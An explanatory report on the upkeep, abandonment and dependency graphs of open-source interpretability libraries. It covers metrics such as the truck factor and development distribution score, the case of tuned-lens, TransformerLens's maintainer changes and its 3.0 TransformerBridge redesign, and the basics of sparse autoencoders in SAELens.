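# Maintenance, abandonment and dependency graphs of open-source interpretability libraries

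## What the libraries do and how upkeep and dependence are measured

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Between input and output, a network computes intermediate numbers called activations. To learn what one part of the network does, researchers usually read the activations there, change some of them, and see how that affects the output. They can do this by hand in PyTorch, the framework in which most of them build networks, but the code is fiddly and has to be rewritten for each new kind of model. So some researchers have published libraries, which are reusable code that others can install and call from their own programs. Six that come up often are TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight, pyvene, baukit and Captum. All six are free and hosted on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code.

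Most of the six libraries began with one person or one research group, so their future is somewhat uncertain. Research groups may be building on each other's tools, so that a good library is maintained after its authors move on, or each group may be writing its own and abandoning it once the paper is out. The evidence for either consists largely of counts that GitHub and the package indexes record automatically, all of which can be misleading.

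### The shared job

The basic device is the hook, a function that a researcher attaches to a point in the model. PyTorch calls the function whenever the computation passes that point and gives it the activations. If the function returns different numbers, the rest of the computation continues from those. In plain PyTorch, a hook that replaces an activation looks roughly like this:

```python
def replace(module, inputs, output):
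    changed = output.clone()
    changed[:, -1, :] = saved    # recorded in an earlier run
    return changed

handle = model.layers[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(replace)
new_scores = model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

Suppose the earlier run used the text "The capital of France is" and this one uses "The capital of Italy is". Without the hook, the model's top prediction for the next word is "Rome". The hook replaces one block's output at the last word with the numbers that block computed for France. If the top prediction is now "Paris", those numbers carried the information about the country. If nothing changes, the information probably travels by another route, or by several at once.

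A library saves the researcher from working out where the hook should go in each model, and from storing and cleaning up everything around it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, survey most of the tools in use at the time. The six libraries approach the job differently:

- TransformerLens, whose repository dates from August 2022 according to Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens* entry, reimplements popular language models in one common form, with hook points around their activations.
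- SAELens trains and studies sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many.
- nnsight turns the researcher's planned changes into a graph and runs it later, if need be on a remote server that holds a model too large for the researcher's own machine.
- pyvene treats an intervention as an object that researchers can train, save and pass on.
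- baukit is a small set of helpers for reading and editing activations; the curated list in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-interpretability* has it down as "light, simple, and well loved".
- Captum estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, for any PyTorch model.

Captum mainly scores inputs, while the other five libraries mostly deal with what happens inside the model. But many of Captum's methods also work by changing something and measuring the effect.

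### How busy a project is

A project's repository stores its code and the full history of changes to it. Each recorded change is called a commit. Counting commits is the most common way to gauge upkeep, but it is crude because a commit can correct a comma or rewrite half the library. A high count also doesn't imply steady work. *From Commits to Confidence* (2025) compares Homebrew-cask, a catalogue of Mac applications with 40,078 commits a year, and the programming language Rust, with 29,759. Rust's commit activity was stable on every time scale in the study, while Homebrew-cask's was unstable on all of them. The odds that three contributors dominated a project were also about 25 times as high among the unstable projects as among the stable ones.

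Releases are the numbered versions that a project publishes for others to install, which for Python code usually means on the index PyPI. They are a better measure than commits of what users receive, but counting them can overstate the pace of development. piwheels' *tuned-lens* (2023) lists eight versions of tuned-lens, a small interpretability library, between 13 March and 18 July 2023. The maintainers withdrew three of the eight, one of them because, according to PyPI's *Tuned Lens* page, nobody could import the package. Two of the other five came out the day after a withdrawn version, presumably as repairs. Counting releases can also understate the work done, since a team may improve its code for a year without publishing one. People who install from PyPI get none of those improvements.

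### How many people it rests on

A contributor is anyone who has had a change accepted, while a maintainer decides which changes to accept and when to release. Contributor lists are easy to obtain, but they overstate how widely the work is spread because they include someone who corrected one typo on the same terms as someone who worked on the library for five years. Maintainer lists, by contrast, are short and often out of date. PyPI, for instance, lists the accounts that are allowed to upload a package, even if their owners haven't looked at it recently.

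The development distribution score tries to do better with a single number:

score = 1 − (commits by the top committer ÷ all commits)

A score from the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Sustainability Ecosystem* measures how widely a project's commits are spread, as 1 minus the top contributor's share. The report surveyed about a thousand active projects in environmental technology and found a median of 0.30, meaning that one programmer made about 70% of the commits in the typical project. Ecosyste.ms, a public service, gathers such data for millions of repositories. Its *GitHub / bltlab/seqscore committers* page gives seqscore, a small research package, a score of 0.09 (1 − 81/89), because one person made 81 of the 89 commits. In July 2025, Ecosyste.ms gave a score of 0.938 to transformers, the Hugging Face package through which most researchers load language models, which had 2,809 committers.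 *The penumbra of open source* (2021) uses the top contributor's share itself and calls a project "dominated" when that share exceeds one half. Nearly every project with only two contributors meets this definition, so the label means little for projects with fewer than three.

The score is simple to calculate, but the inputs are often wrong. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / btskinner/rscorecard committers* page lists 154 commits and five committers for a small data package. The top committer has 56 commits, which gives a healthy-looking score of 0.636 (1 − 56/154). However, four of the five committers appear to be one person using two names and several email addresses. Merging them gives that person 153 of the 154 commits and lowers the score to 0.006. Even with correct names, a project that two people share equally scores 0.5, as does one where a single person does half the work and fifty others do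 one percent each, although the risk from a departure is very different in the two projects.

The truck factor addresses that worry more directly. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble (the truck is the one that runs them over). Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, turned the idea into a procedure. For each developer and each file they compute a degree of authorship:

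DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Suppose one developer created a file and changed it twice, and a colleague later changed it ten times. The creator scores 3.95 and the colleague 4.58. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Both qualify, which seems right, since either could probably look after the file alone.

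The procedure then removes the developer who authored the most files, then the next, and stops once fewer than half the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Suppose a project has ten files with one author each. If Ana wrote six, Ben three and Chloe one, losing Ana leaves only four files with an author, so the truck factor is 1. If they wrote four, three and three, losing Ana leaves six and losing Ben as well leaves three, so the truck factor is 2.

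Among 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of 2 or less. Avelino and colleagues surveyed the developers, who agreed at least partly about who the main authors were in 84% of valid answers but accepted the truck factor in only 53%. It seems easier to identify who wrote a system than to predict whether it would stall without them. The truck factor also depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, the Mac package manager, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included its thousands of short installation recipes, and 2 without them. An interpretability library that keeps a small file for every supported model could have an inflated truck factor for the same reason.

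Both measures use only commits, so someone who spends the week reviewing other people's changes and answering questions may be essential to a project but barely count in either measure.

### Who uses it

Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to repositories. They accumulate over the years because people rarely remove them when they stop using something. In January 2026, CleverHans, a library for testing models against hostile inputs, had 6,402 stars, although its last commit was in 2023 (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026, *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*).

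Download counts are an imperfect measure of use because machines do much of the downloading. Many projects run automatic tests that reinstall every package they need after each change. In 2026, pepy.tech listed 14,659 downloads in thirty days for *torchlens*, an activation-extraction package, including test traffic. It listed 142 for the latest day, less than a third of the daily average. The most popular version made up 2.8% of the quarter's downloads. People mostly install the newest version of a package, so downloads spread this thinly across versions suggest automated copying of old ones, though the page alone can't confirm this.

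A package's dependents are the packages or repositories that need it in order to run, and a dependency graph shows each of these links as an arrow. The number of dependents is the most relevant count for judging whether tools build on one another. It is also the count most likely to be too low, because most research code never becomes a package and much of it lists its requirements in a notebook or nowhere at all. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org : nnsight* page showed 2,970 downloads in the previous month but only two dependent packages and one dependent repository. Optional links also complicate the count. A new tool described on PyPI's *interp-lab* page can work with SAELens, TransformerLens and nnsight, but each only if the user asks for it at installation, so interp-lab could count as a dependent of all three or of none, depending on the convention used.

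A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. People usually make one to propose a change to the original or just to have a copy, though occasionally a fork is a breakaway version. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / alan-cooney / TransformerLens* page describes a fork with no stars and no forks of its own. Even a hundred forks like this would not indicate that the project had split.

### When a quiet project counts as abandoned

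Studies of abandonment usually set the cut-off at 180 days. Owotogbe and colleagues apply this cut-off to 28 tools for testing the robustness of machine-learning models. They call a project active if its default branch, the main line of its code, received a commit in the 180 days before they collected the data, and inactive otherwise. On 21 January 2026, five of the tools were active and 22 were inactive. The remaining one was archived, meaning its owner had used a GitHub setting that makes a repository read-only.

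The archived flag is the clearest sign that a project is no longer maintained, since somebody has to set it on purpose. Its absence is weak evidence of upkeep, because the ratio of 22 inactive tools to every archived one suggests that owners often stop maintaining a project without archiving it. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore use "abandoned" only for projects with the flag or an explicit statement from a maintainer, and "inactive" for those that have neither but show no activity. Users are less careful. For example, the list that praises baukit also describes the library Graphpatch as "promising but abandoned" without giving a criterion.

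Whether a library counts as active depends on the cut-off. The Linux Foundation survey counted a project as active if it had one commit or one closed issue (a resolved bug report or request) within a year, so a library whose last activity was eight months ago would count as active in that survey but not under the 180-day rule. The results of large studies of how long research software survives, such as *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025), which covers 18,247 repositories, also depend on the definition they use.

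A more basic objection is that finished software needs no commits. A function that computes an average correctly today will do so in ten years, and a library that does one small job well may have nothing left to fix. Owotogbe and colleagues grant that an inactive tool may still be usable. The Linux Foundation also allows for this in its current health scores. Its page for *OpenDSM*, an energy-metering project, has a criterion for whether the code is "actively developed or appropriately stable".

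The objection has some force for interpretability libraries, but less than it would for a sorting routine. These libraries depend on PyTorch and usually transformers, and both keep changing. In July 2025 the latest release of transformers was three days old. A finished library can still break when one of its dependencies changes, and how soon that happens depends on its design. TransformerLens reimplements each model architecture, so it needs new code for every new family of models. A thin layer of hooks like baukit's may work on models that didn't exist when its author last updated it. Somebody who only wants to rerun an old experiment can install the old versions of the library and its dependencies, and doesn't need a maintainer. The counts above don't show whether a library runs with current software on current models, which is what a user would most like to know.

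### The case of tuned-lens

The library tuned-lens shows what happens when one applies all of these measures at once. It replaces the last few layers of a language model with a simple learned transformation, so that a researcher can see what the model would have predicted had it stopped early. FAR AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, hosts the code. Ecosyste.ms' *tuned-lens* record, as it stood on 4 September 2025, contains the following:

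| Measure | Value | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release | 18 July 2023 | abandoned |
| Latest push of code to GitHub | 7 August 2025 | maintained |
| Archived flag | not set | maintained, weakly |
| Issues in the past year | 3 opened, none closed | abandoned |
| Active maintainers | none listed | abandoned |
| Stars | 512, up from 422 in October 2024 | growing interest |
| Downloads in the previous month | 368 | modest use |
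| Dependent packages | 0 | nothing built on it |
| Dependent repositories | 1 | almost nothing built on it |

Under the 180-day rule, tuned-lens counts as active in September 2025 because of a single push in August, which is weak evidence of maintenance. The previous recorded push was on 2 June 2024, fourteen months earlier, so the library would have counted as inactive under the same rule on 1 January 2025. The repository was about three kilobytes larger after the August push. The active classification also assumes that this push went to the default branch, but GitHub's push date covers every branch, and the commit statistics that would show which branch was updated are missing from the record.

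The record also shows no merged pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer has accepted) in the past year, but this may be misleading. Maintainers can bring in a change by other means, and GitHub's data then lists the request as closed without a merge. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise found no merged pull requests in their data for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a busy project that closed 285 of the requests opened in 2020 alone.

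The figure of one dependent repository for tuned-lens is too low. An older page from about June 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*, gives the same total but lists six repositories. Two of the six appear only because their owners uploaded experiment logs that included a list of installed packages. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : tuned-lens* also lists one Docker image (a ready-made software environment) that contains the library and, judging by the account name, appears to belong to the maintainer. So a handful of researchers used tuned-lens in their own experiments, but no package on record requires it.

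Whether the library counts as abandoned depends on what a user needs from it. Someone who needs a bug fix should probably call it abandoned, because the August 2025 changes had not reached PyPI a month later and the three new issues were still open. But version 0.2.0 may be all that is needed to repeat a 2023 experiment.

### Three tests of accumulation

No single count is enough to measure accumulation, so it helps to define it in advance. Three tests cover most of it, and a library can pass one and fail the others.

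1. Later tools import earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in dictionary-learning, a package for training sparse autoencoders that its developers built on top of nnsight. A required dependency is stronger evidence than an optional one, and a dependent from another laboratory is stronger than one from the same group. On the available record tuned-lens fails.

2. Upkeep survives the author's departure. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) supplies a usable definition: a project survives if all the developers in its truck factor leave and new ones take over the maintenance. The difficulty lies in knowing that someone has left. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and in which those who had apparently abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. A gap in the commits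 is therefore poor evidence of departure unless the person has said so or a successor has visibly taken over.

3. Work on one task gathers in few packages. By 2024 this was not happening with sparse autoencoders. Ferrando and colleagues name SAELens, dictionary-learning and three further implementations, and remark that the tools offer "overlapping sets of features". They likewise list two other tools, Ecco and VISIT, beside tuned-lens for viewing a model's predictions layer by layer. Some duplication is healthy in a young field, where nobody yet knows the best design, so the number to watch is how many of the rival packages still attract new work a few years later.

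## TransformerLens: changes of maintainer and a redesign

TransformerLens has survived its author's departure. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 and had handed it on by early 2024. At least three people have maintained it since, most recently Jonah Larson, who announced a redesigned version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. The library used to contain its own rewritten copy of every language model it supported, but it now wraps the versions in Hugging Face's transformers package.

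### From Garçon to TransformerLens

Nanda used to work on the interpretability team at Anthropic, where Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built an internal tool called Garçon for looking inside models. After leaving to do independent research, Nanda had nothing like it. In a note in the library's README (Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy from spring 2024), Nanda recalls getting "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There were good free packages for running and training models, but very little for finding out how they work inside. So Nanda wrote the library, first called EasyTransformer, and modelled its main features on Garçon's interface. Nanda wanted people outside the big laboratories to be able to do useful work on a small model in an online notebook.

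*Transformer-lens*, a copy of the release notes kept by the security company Safety, lists Nanda as the author of the first three changes in version 1.1.0. The fourth, by Alan Cooney, made the version numbering clearer. According to Safety, Joseph Bloom's first accepted change came in version 1.2. The repository was still under Nanda's personal account then, but it later moved to an organisation account, TransformerLensOrg. Several people can hold full rights there, so a change of maintainer no longer depends on one person's login.

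Bloom maintained the library after Nanda and before Bryce Meyer. A profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, describes Bloom as "one of two current maintainers". It doesn't name the other, though Cooney is a reasonable guess. The README from spring 2024 lists Bloom as maintainer, and its suggested citation lists Nanda and Bloom as joint authors.

Bloom maintained TransformerLens as a sideline to independent research on models that learn to act from recorded behaviour. Donors on Manifund gave $51,400 for the research, and a Lightspeed grant covered another six months. Bloom's progress report to the donors covers research findings but doesn't mention maintaining TransformerLens. Bloom then switched to sparse autoencoders and wrote a second library, for training them. This presumably left little time to review other people's code.

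### Two software engineers take over

At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to become the primary maintainer. Meyer describes working part-time for the first month in *TransformerLens 2.0*. Many pull requests had long been waiting for an answer. Meyer and the contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from about 20 people. These added support for the Mixtral and Llama 3 models, among other things.

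Around 20 people had written usable changes to the library, but nobody had had the time to review them. The backlog of bug reports and requests took longer to clear, and Ecosyste.ms still listed 78 open issues on 22 May 2024.

Meyer also did maintenance work that researchers have little reason to do. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and held 18 components, so Meyer gave each component its own file without changing how users call them. The online documentation often described unreleased features because it updated with every accepted change. Meyer moved new work to a development branch, and the documentation now updates only when there is a new release.

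The second handover came in February 2026, when Meyer needed "to take a step back" and Larson became primary maintainer. Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience, had worked with Meyer on earlier projects and heard about the library from him. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from summer 2025 and began contributing that autumn. Meyer kept helping until version 3.0 was finished, and the README from mid-2026 lists both as maintainers, so strictly speaking Nanda's is the only departure the library has survived so far.

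Both successors came through personal contacts. Bloom happened to be talking to Meyer, and Meyer already knew Larson. Neither account mentions an open search. This has worked twice, and the second time an overlap of several months gave Larson time to learn the code. It probably helped that neither successor is a researcher with papers of their own to finish. But a project that finds maintainers this way could easily fail to find the next one.

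### How much activity there has been

Releases have been frequent since Meyer took over. The piwheels page for *transformer-lens* lists 25 versions from 2.0.1 in June 2024 to 2.16.1 on 19 June 2025, or about one every two weeks. The longest gap between listed versions is 84 days, in spring 2025, but the actual gap was shorter because version 2.15.1, which is missing from the list, came out during that time.

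The newest release on record is 3.1.0, listed in DepScope's *transformer-lens*, an automated package report of 30 April 2026. It came out within 13 days of the 3.0 announcement. Larson had promised quick patch releases, and more 3.x versions have very likely come out since. DepScope counted 63 versions and 19,350 downloads a week. Even allowing for downloads by automated tests, that is far more than the few hundred a month for tuned-lens. DepScope scores the package 25 out of 25 for maintenance and 0 out of 15 for community. The zero may only mean that the site had no data, since the project had 20 contributors in a single month.

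GitHub's numbering gives a rough idea of how much users ask of the maintainers. Issues, pull requests and discussions share one sequence, which starts at 1 in each repository, and someone has to read each item even if it leads to no commit. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.1, from 19 November 2024, included pull request 786, which works out at about 29 new items a month since August 2022. The notes for version 2.15.1, a few months later, include number 916.

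### Who has paid for it

In 2024, Meyer hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year. Part of the money in 2025 came from crowdfunding. The Manifund proposal *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* was for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, Meyer's mentee, who had contributed for about a year. A full $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025.

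Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for two months. Nanda also disclosed a conflict of interest as the library's creator, but added that they had not been involved for some time. Callum McDougall, whose ARENA course teaches interpretability with TransformerLens, wrote in support that keeping such libraries running is "a neglected and difficult task". The sums are small for a library that more than 500 public repositories rely on, by another supporter's count.

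In a later update, Meyer reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year but didn't name the funder. Larson took over about a month after the year ended. The timing fits a lapse in funding, but it also fits many other explanations, and Larson gives no reason for Meyer's withdrawal. Larson also doesn't say in the announcement who pays for the work now.

### The original design: one implementation for every model

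Up to version 2, a researcher loaded a model with one call:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
```

The library then did four things:

1. It read the model's settings, such as the number of layers, and translated them into its own format.
2. It built an empty model from its own code. The same code served GPT-2, Llama and every other supported family, with switches for the differences between them.
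3. It copied in the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), after renaming and reshaping them to fit.
4. It adjusted some of the weights to make them easier to analyse.

The first three steps made analysis code portable between models. In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, the sixth block is called `transformer.h.5`, and one matrix holds the weights for three parts of its attention mechanism. In Llama, the corresponding block is `model.layers.5`, and the three parts have separate matrices. TransformerLens calls the block `blocks.5` in both models and stores the attention weights in the same shape. A function that finds, say, attention heads that copy earlier words could run on another model if the user changed the model name in the loading call.

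The fourth step relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Before a layer reads its input, the model normalises the activations, multiplies them by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The layer then multiplies the result by its weights W and adds a bias c. If x is the normalised activation,

W(γx + β) + c = (Wγ)x + (Wβ + c)

On the right-hand side, the scale and shift have become part of the layer's weights and bias, which is called folding. For example, for a single number x = 2, with γ = 3, β = 1, W = 0.5 and c = 0, the original layer receives 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and returns 3.5. The folded layer has a weight of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, so it receives 2 and also returns 3.5.

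The library also centred some weights. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of the activations before they enter a layer, so the library could remove that average from the weights that produce the activations without affecting any layer. This step doesn't apply to Llama, whose normalisation doesn't subtract the average. At the output, the library subtracted the same amount from all the logits, the raw scores for each possible next word, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 7, 5 and 3 become 2, 0 and −2, and the first word's probability stays at 87%.

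These changes make it simpler to work out how much each layer added to the score of a particular word, which is called direct logit attribution. The model's predictions stay the same, apart from rounding, but its internal values change. In the example above, the layer's input is 7 in the original model and 2 in the folded one.

### What rewriting cost

Someone had to add each new model family to the shared code by hand. In version 1.15.0, for instance, one outside contributor added the Phi and Gemma models and another added Qwen1.5, according to Safety's copy of the release notes. When Meyer asked users about the library in 2024, missing models were among the most common complaints, and many people didn't know how to add one. Meyer expected the problem to grow as more models came out.

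A missing model is at least obvious. A more worrying problem was that a rewritten model might differ slightly from the real one. Llama models, for example, represent the position of a word by rotating pairs of activations. At position m, pair number i turns by the angle

m × b^(−2i/d)

where d is the number of activations involved and b is a constant called the base. Many older models use a base of 10,000, while Llama 3 uses 500,000. For a pair halfway along the list, at position 100, the angle is 1 radian with the smaller base and 0.14 with the larger. A program with the wrong base still runs and may well produce passable text, but the researcher is no longer studying the published model.

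TransformerLens had problems of this kind. The notes for version 2.8.1 list a change to "set correct rotary base for Llama-3.1 series". Version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their behaviour in transformers and fixed strange outputs from BLOOM models when the library reused earlier calculations. Versions 2.15.0 and 2.15.1 made further fixes for Llama.

Some of the differences were small. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts are chosen, and this causes a larger difference. The standard deviation of the error in the logits was still only about 0.002, whereas the scores of a likely and an unlikely word usually differ by several units. A few errors could be much larger than this, though, and the test does not measure the effect of a wrong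 base in Llama.

It is hard to know how many published findings came from a mismatched model. Findings from small models are probably the safest. Meyer explained in 2024 that automatic tests covered the smaller models in each family, but that even the smallest Llama, with 7 billion weights, was too large to test that way. Errors were therefore most likely to go unnoticed in the larger models, which researchers increasingly wanted to study. Meyer proposed that contributors show that a new model's logits matched Hugging Face's, and version 2.8.1 added a notebook for comparing them.

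### Wrapping the original model instead

Meyer's 2.0 announcement had suggested three possible solutions. The library could put a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, let outsiders publish support for new models as plug-ins, or rearrange its settings so that models shared more code. Meyer thought it very likely that none of these would be the solution. Version 3.0 essentially takes the first approach.

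The new component, TransformerBridge, loads the Hugging Face model and runs it with Hugging Face's own code. (nnsight also works on the original model.) A small Python class called an architecture adapter records where each part of that model is, and the bridge attaches hook points to those parts under common names. For two familiar families the mapping begins like this:

| Part of the model | GPT-2 in Hugging Face | Llama in Hugging Face | Common name |
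|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed` |
| Layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |
| Output scores | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `unembed` |

Analysis code remains portable because it uses only the names in the last column. A mismatch is much less likely because there is no second implementation to get wrong. One adapter also covers every model with the same architecture, including the many fine-tuned variants that people have uploaded.

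Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch. The number of architectures is the better measure of progress, and it about doubled from the roughly two dozen model families that Larson counts at the time of version 2.0. The number of models rose far more, from about 200 in version 2 by Meyer's count, but 9,000 models is nearly 190 per architecture, so many of them must be closely related. Some may also be untested, since the project's table marks which models have passed verification.

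Adding an architecture still takes work. The guide for developers, TransformerLens' *Contributing*, describes most of it as bookkeeping. The author writes the adapter, registers it in four places and adds two sets of tests. A verification program then checks the new model in phases:

- The first compares its output with Hugging Face's, and the model must score 100%.
- The next two cover the hooks and the optional weight adjustments. The model needs 75% in each, and its logits and overall prediction error must match the reference.
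- The fourth rates the quality of generated text. A low score leads to a note in the registry but never to a failure.

An adapter can build on an earlier one. The Qwen3.5 adapter inherits most of its structure from the Qwen3 adapter and adds support for a new type of attention layer. Some models need an adapter that does more than list names. Gemma multiplies its word embeddings by a constant while it runs, so its adapter has to build that constant into the weights before anyone folds them. If the adapter's author forgets, the model works normally until a researcher turns on the weight adjustments.

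Developers also have to tell bugs from rounding errors. The guide suggests running both versions of the model at double precision. If the difference between them shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding. If it stays the same size, it came from a bug.

Wrapping means that the maintainers inherit Hugging Face's bugs too. According to the library's reference documentation, the adapter for the Apertus models contains a patch for a bug in transformers, and the maintainers can remove the patch once Hugging Face fixes the bug. The same adapter makes the model use a basic form of attention, because the hooks need to read the attention pattern. The verification program doesn't yet cover Mamba models, which lack the usual attention layers. According to the README, their output matches Hugging Face's exactly, and 81 separate tests check them, but Larson describes the support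 as a rough proof of concept.

Wrapping looks like the better choice for a project with one or two maintainers. Rewriting gave researchers a single, fairly readable implementation that showed how a transformer works, and newcomers may miss having it. But it committed the maintainers to copying every new design in the field. Writing an adapter is less work, and an outsider can do it without knowing the rest of the library.

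Larson hopes to automate part of that job as well, and in April 2026 was building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. A contributor would then finish the draft, though the process might eventually need no contributor. The task suits an AI model because the verification program can check the result against a known answer. However, the developers' guide warns that a new model can pass overall and still have a faulty adapter, so somebody should look at the individual scores.

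### Two systems in one repository

The old design, HookedTransformer, still works in version 3.0 and will keep working throughout the 3.x series. The bridge also has a compatibility layer that accepts the old names for hook points and model parts, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` returns the same values as its new name, `blocks.0.hook_in`. The migration guide sets no hard deadline for switching.

In April 2026 Larson intended to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version but left the formal decision open. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now carries a warning that the next major version will remove it. That version is also due to replace short model names such as "gpt2" with the full names on Hugging Face. The old names for hook points may be removed too, because every alias adds maintenance work.

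Until then, the maintainers must look after two systems. A change to one usually needs a matching change to the other, and the developers' guide describes drift between the two systems as "a steady source of bugs". According to the guide, contributors should update both in the same pull request.

The old system is now tested less thoroughly. The maintainers have suspended its acceptance tests, which load full models and check them from start to finish. They attribute this to test pollution, in which one test leaves behind changes that interfere with another, so the suspension doesn't show that HookedTransformer itself is faulty. Smaller tests of individual parts still run, but changes to its internals are now "essentially untested at the acceptance level", according to the guide. The maintainers might not notice if they broke code that people's old notebooks depend on.

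### What new versions do to old research code

Researchers tend to write the code for a paper against whatever version is current, and few return to it afterwards. Its fate depends on which upgrade a later user attempts:

| Upgrade | What changed | Likely effect on old code |
|---|---|---|
| EasyTransformer to TransformerLens | The name and some functions | Stops with an error |
| 1.0 to 1.17 | Some names and features, with no full list | May stop with an error |
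| 1.17 to 2.0 | Little, apart from a recent sparse-autoencoder feature that moved to SAELens | Mostly runs |
| 2.x to 3.x, keeping HookedTransformer | Two outdated features gone; Python 3.10 or later required | Mostly runs |
| HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge | Weights no longer adjusted on loading; four loading options gone | May run and give different numbers |

The first breaking change came early, and TransformerLens' old tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, includes a separate installation command for people who still had EasyTransformer code to run. Meyer found several more breaking changes from the 1.x series, mostly changed names, while updating old demonstrations, and decided that tracking down the rest wasn't worth the time. A project written for version 1.0 might therefore not work with 1.17.

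Meyer adopted semantic versioning from version 2.0. Under this convention, developers raise the last number in a version such as 2.15.1 when they fix a bug, the middle number when they add something, and the first number only when they remove something. Code written for 2.0 should therefore run on every later 2.x version. Two features that Meyer marked as outdated in 2.0 stayed until 3.0.

This convention protects users from crashes better than from changed results. Version 2.9.0 stopped adding a start-of-text marker by default for BLOOM models, which can alter every activation that follows. Version 2.8.1, numbered as a bug fix, corrected the base for Llama 3.1. Both changes were improvements, and it made sense not to hold them until the next major version. But the same script could give different numbers before and after an upgrade that was supposed to be safe. Recording the exact version,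 including the last digit, makes an experiment easier to repeat.

The switch to TransformerBridge carries the same risk on a larger scale. The bridge loads Hugging Face's weights without folding or centring them. If a researcher replaces the old loading call with the new one and changes nothing else, the hook names still work and no error appears, but a layer that received 2 in the earlier example now receives 7.

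This change doesn't affect final probabilities. It also shouldn't affect the outcome of swapping an activation between two runs, as in the test with France and Italy, if both runs load the model the same way. But it can change the results of direct logit attribution and any other method that interprets individual weights or activations. Calling `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old adjustments. The migration guide explains this clearly, but users whose old notebooks still run without errors may see no reason to read it.

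Four loading options have no replacement yet, including the one that spread a model over several GPUs. Larson has asked users who need these options to describe their use cases, and planned to work out multi-GPU loading within about three months of the release. Those users can keep using HookedTransformer for now, but once a future version removes it, they will need an old release of TransformerLens.

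## SAELens: a library tied to one method

Joseph Bloom's second library, SAELens, trains and applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers can use TransformerLens for almost any method that needs activations, but SAELens would have little purpose if they gave up on SAEs. That became a real possibility in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority.

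### Training an SAE and putting it into a model

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE tries to separate them. It encodes the activation as a longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then decodes that list back into an activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as

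f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the original activation, a list of D numbers.
- f is the list of L feature values. L is usually much larger than D.
- W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and bias.
- W_dec and b_dec are the decoder's weights and bias. Each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature.
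- σ is a function that turns negative values into zero. Some versions remove small positive values as well.
- â is the reconstructed activation.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. In the standard version, S is the L1 norm of f, which here is the sum of the feature values. The optional term L_aux, with weight α, discourages features from staying permanently inactive.

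Suppose two features with values 3 and 1 reproduce an activation exactly, and dropping the weaker one leaves a squared error of 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.4 with both features and 1.3 with only the stronger one, so training favours keeping both. With λ = 2, the losses are 8 and 7, so training favours dropping the weaker one. The L1 penalty also tends to make features weaker than they should be. In the second case, recording the stronger feature as 2 instead of 3 would lower the loss from 7 to 6. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the k largest values and omitting S.

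Most users load an SAE that someone else has published, rather than training their own, and insert it at a hook point in the model. SAELens encodes the activation at that point, applies any changes the researcher wants to the features, and passes the decoded result to the rest of the model. For example, a researcher can set feature 1000 to zero throughout a text and see which predictions change.

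Because the reconstruction is imperfect, inserting an SAE alters the model even if the researcher changes nothing else. Bloom's post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. GPT-2's prediction loss is normally 3.3, and with one of these SAEs inserted it was between 3.3 and 3.6. SAELens can correct for this by adding the missing part, a − â, back to the SAE's output. The model then behaves normally until the researcher changes a feature, so any difference comes from that change.

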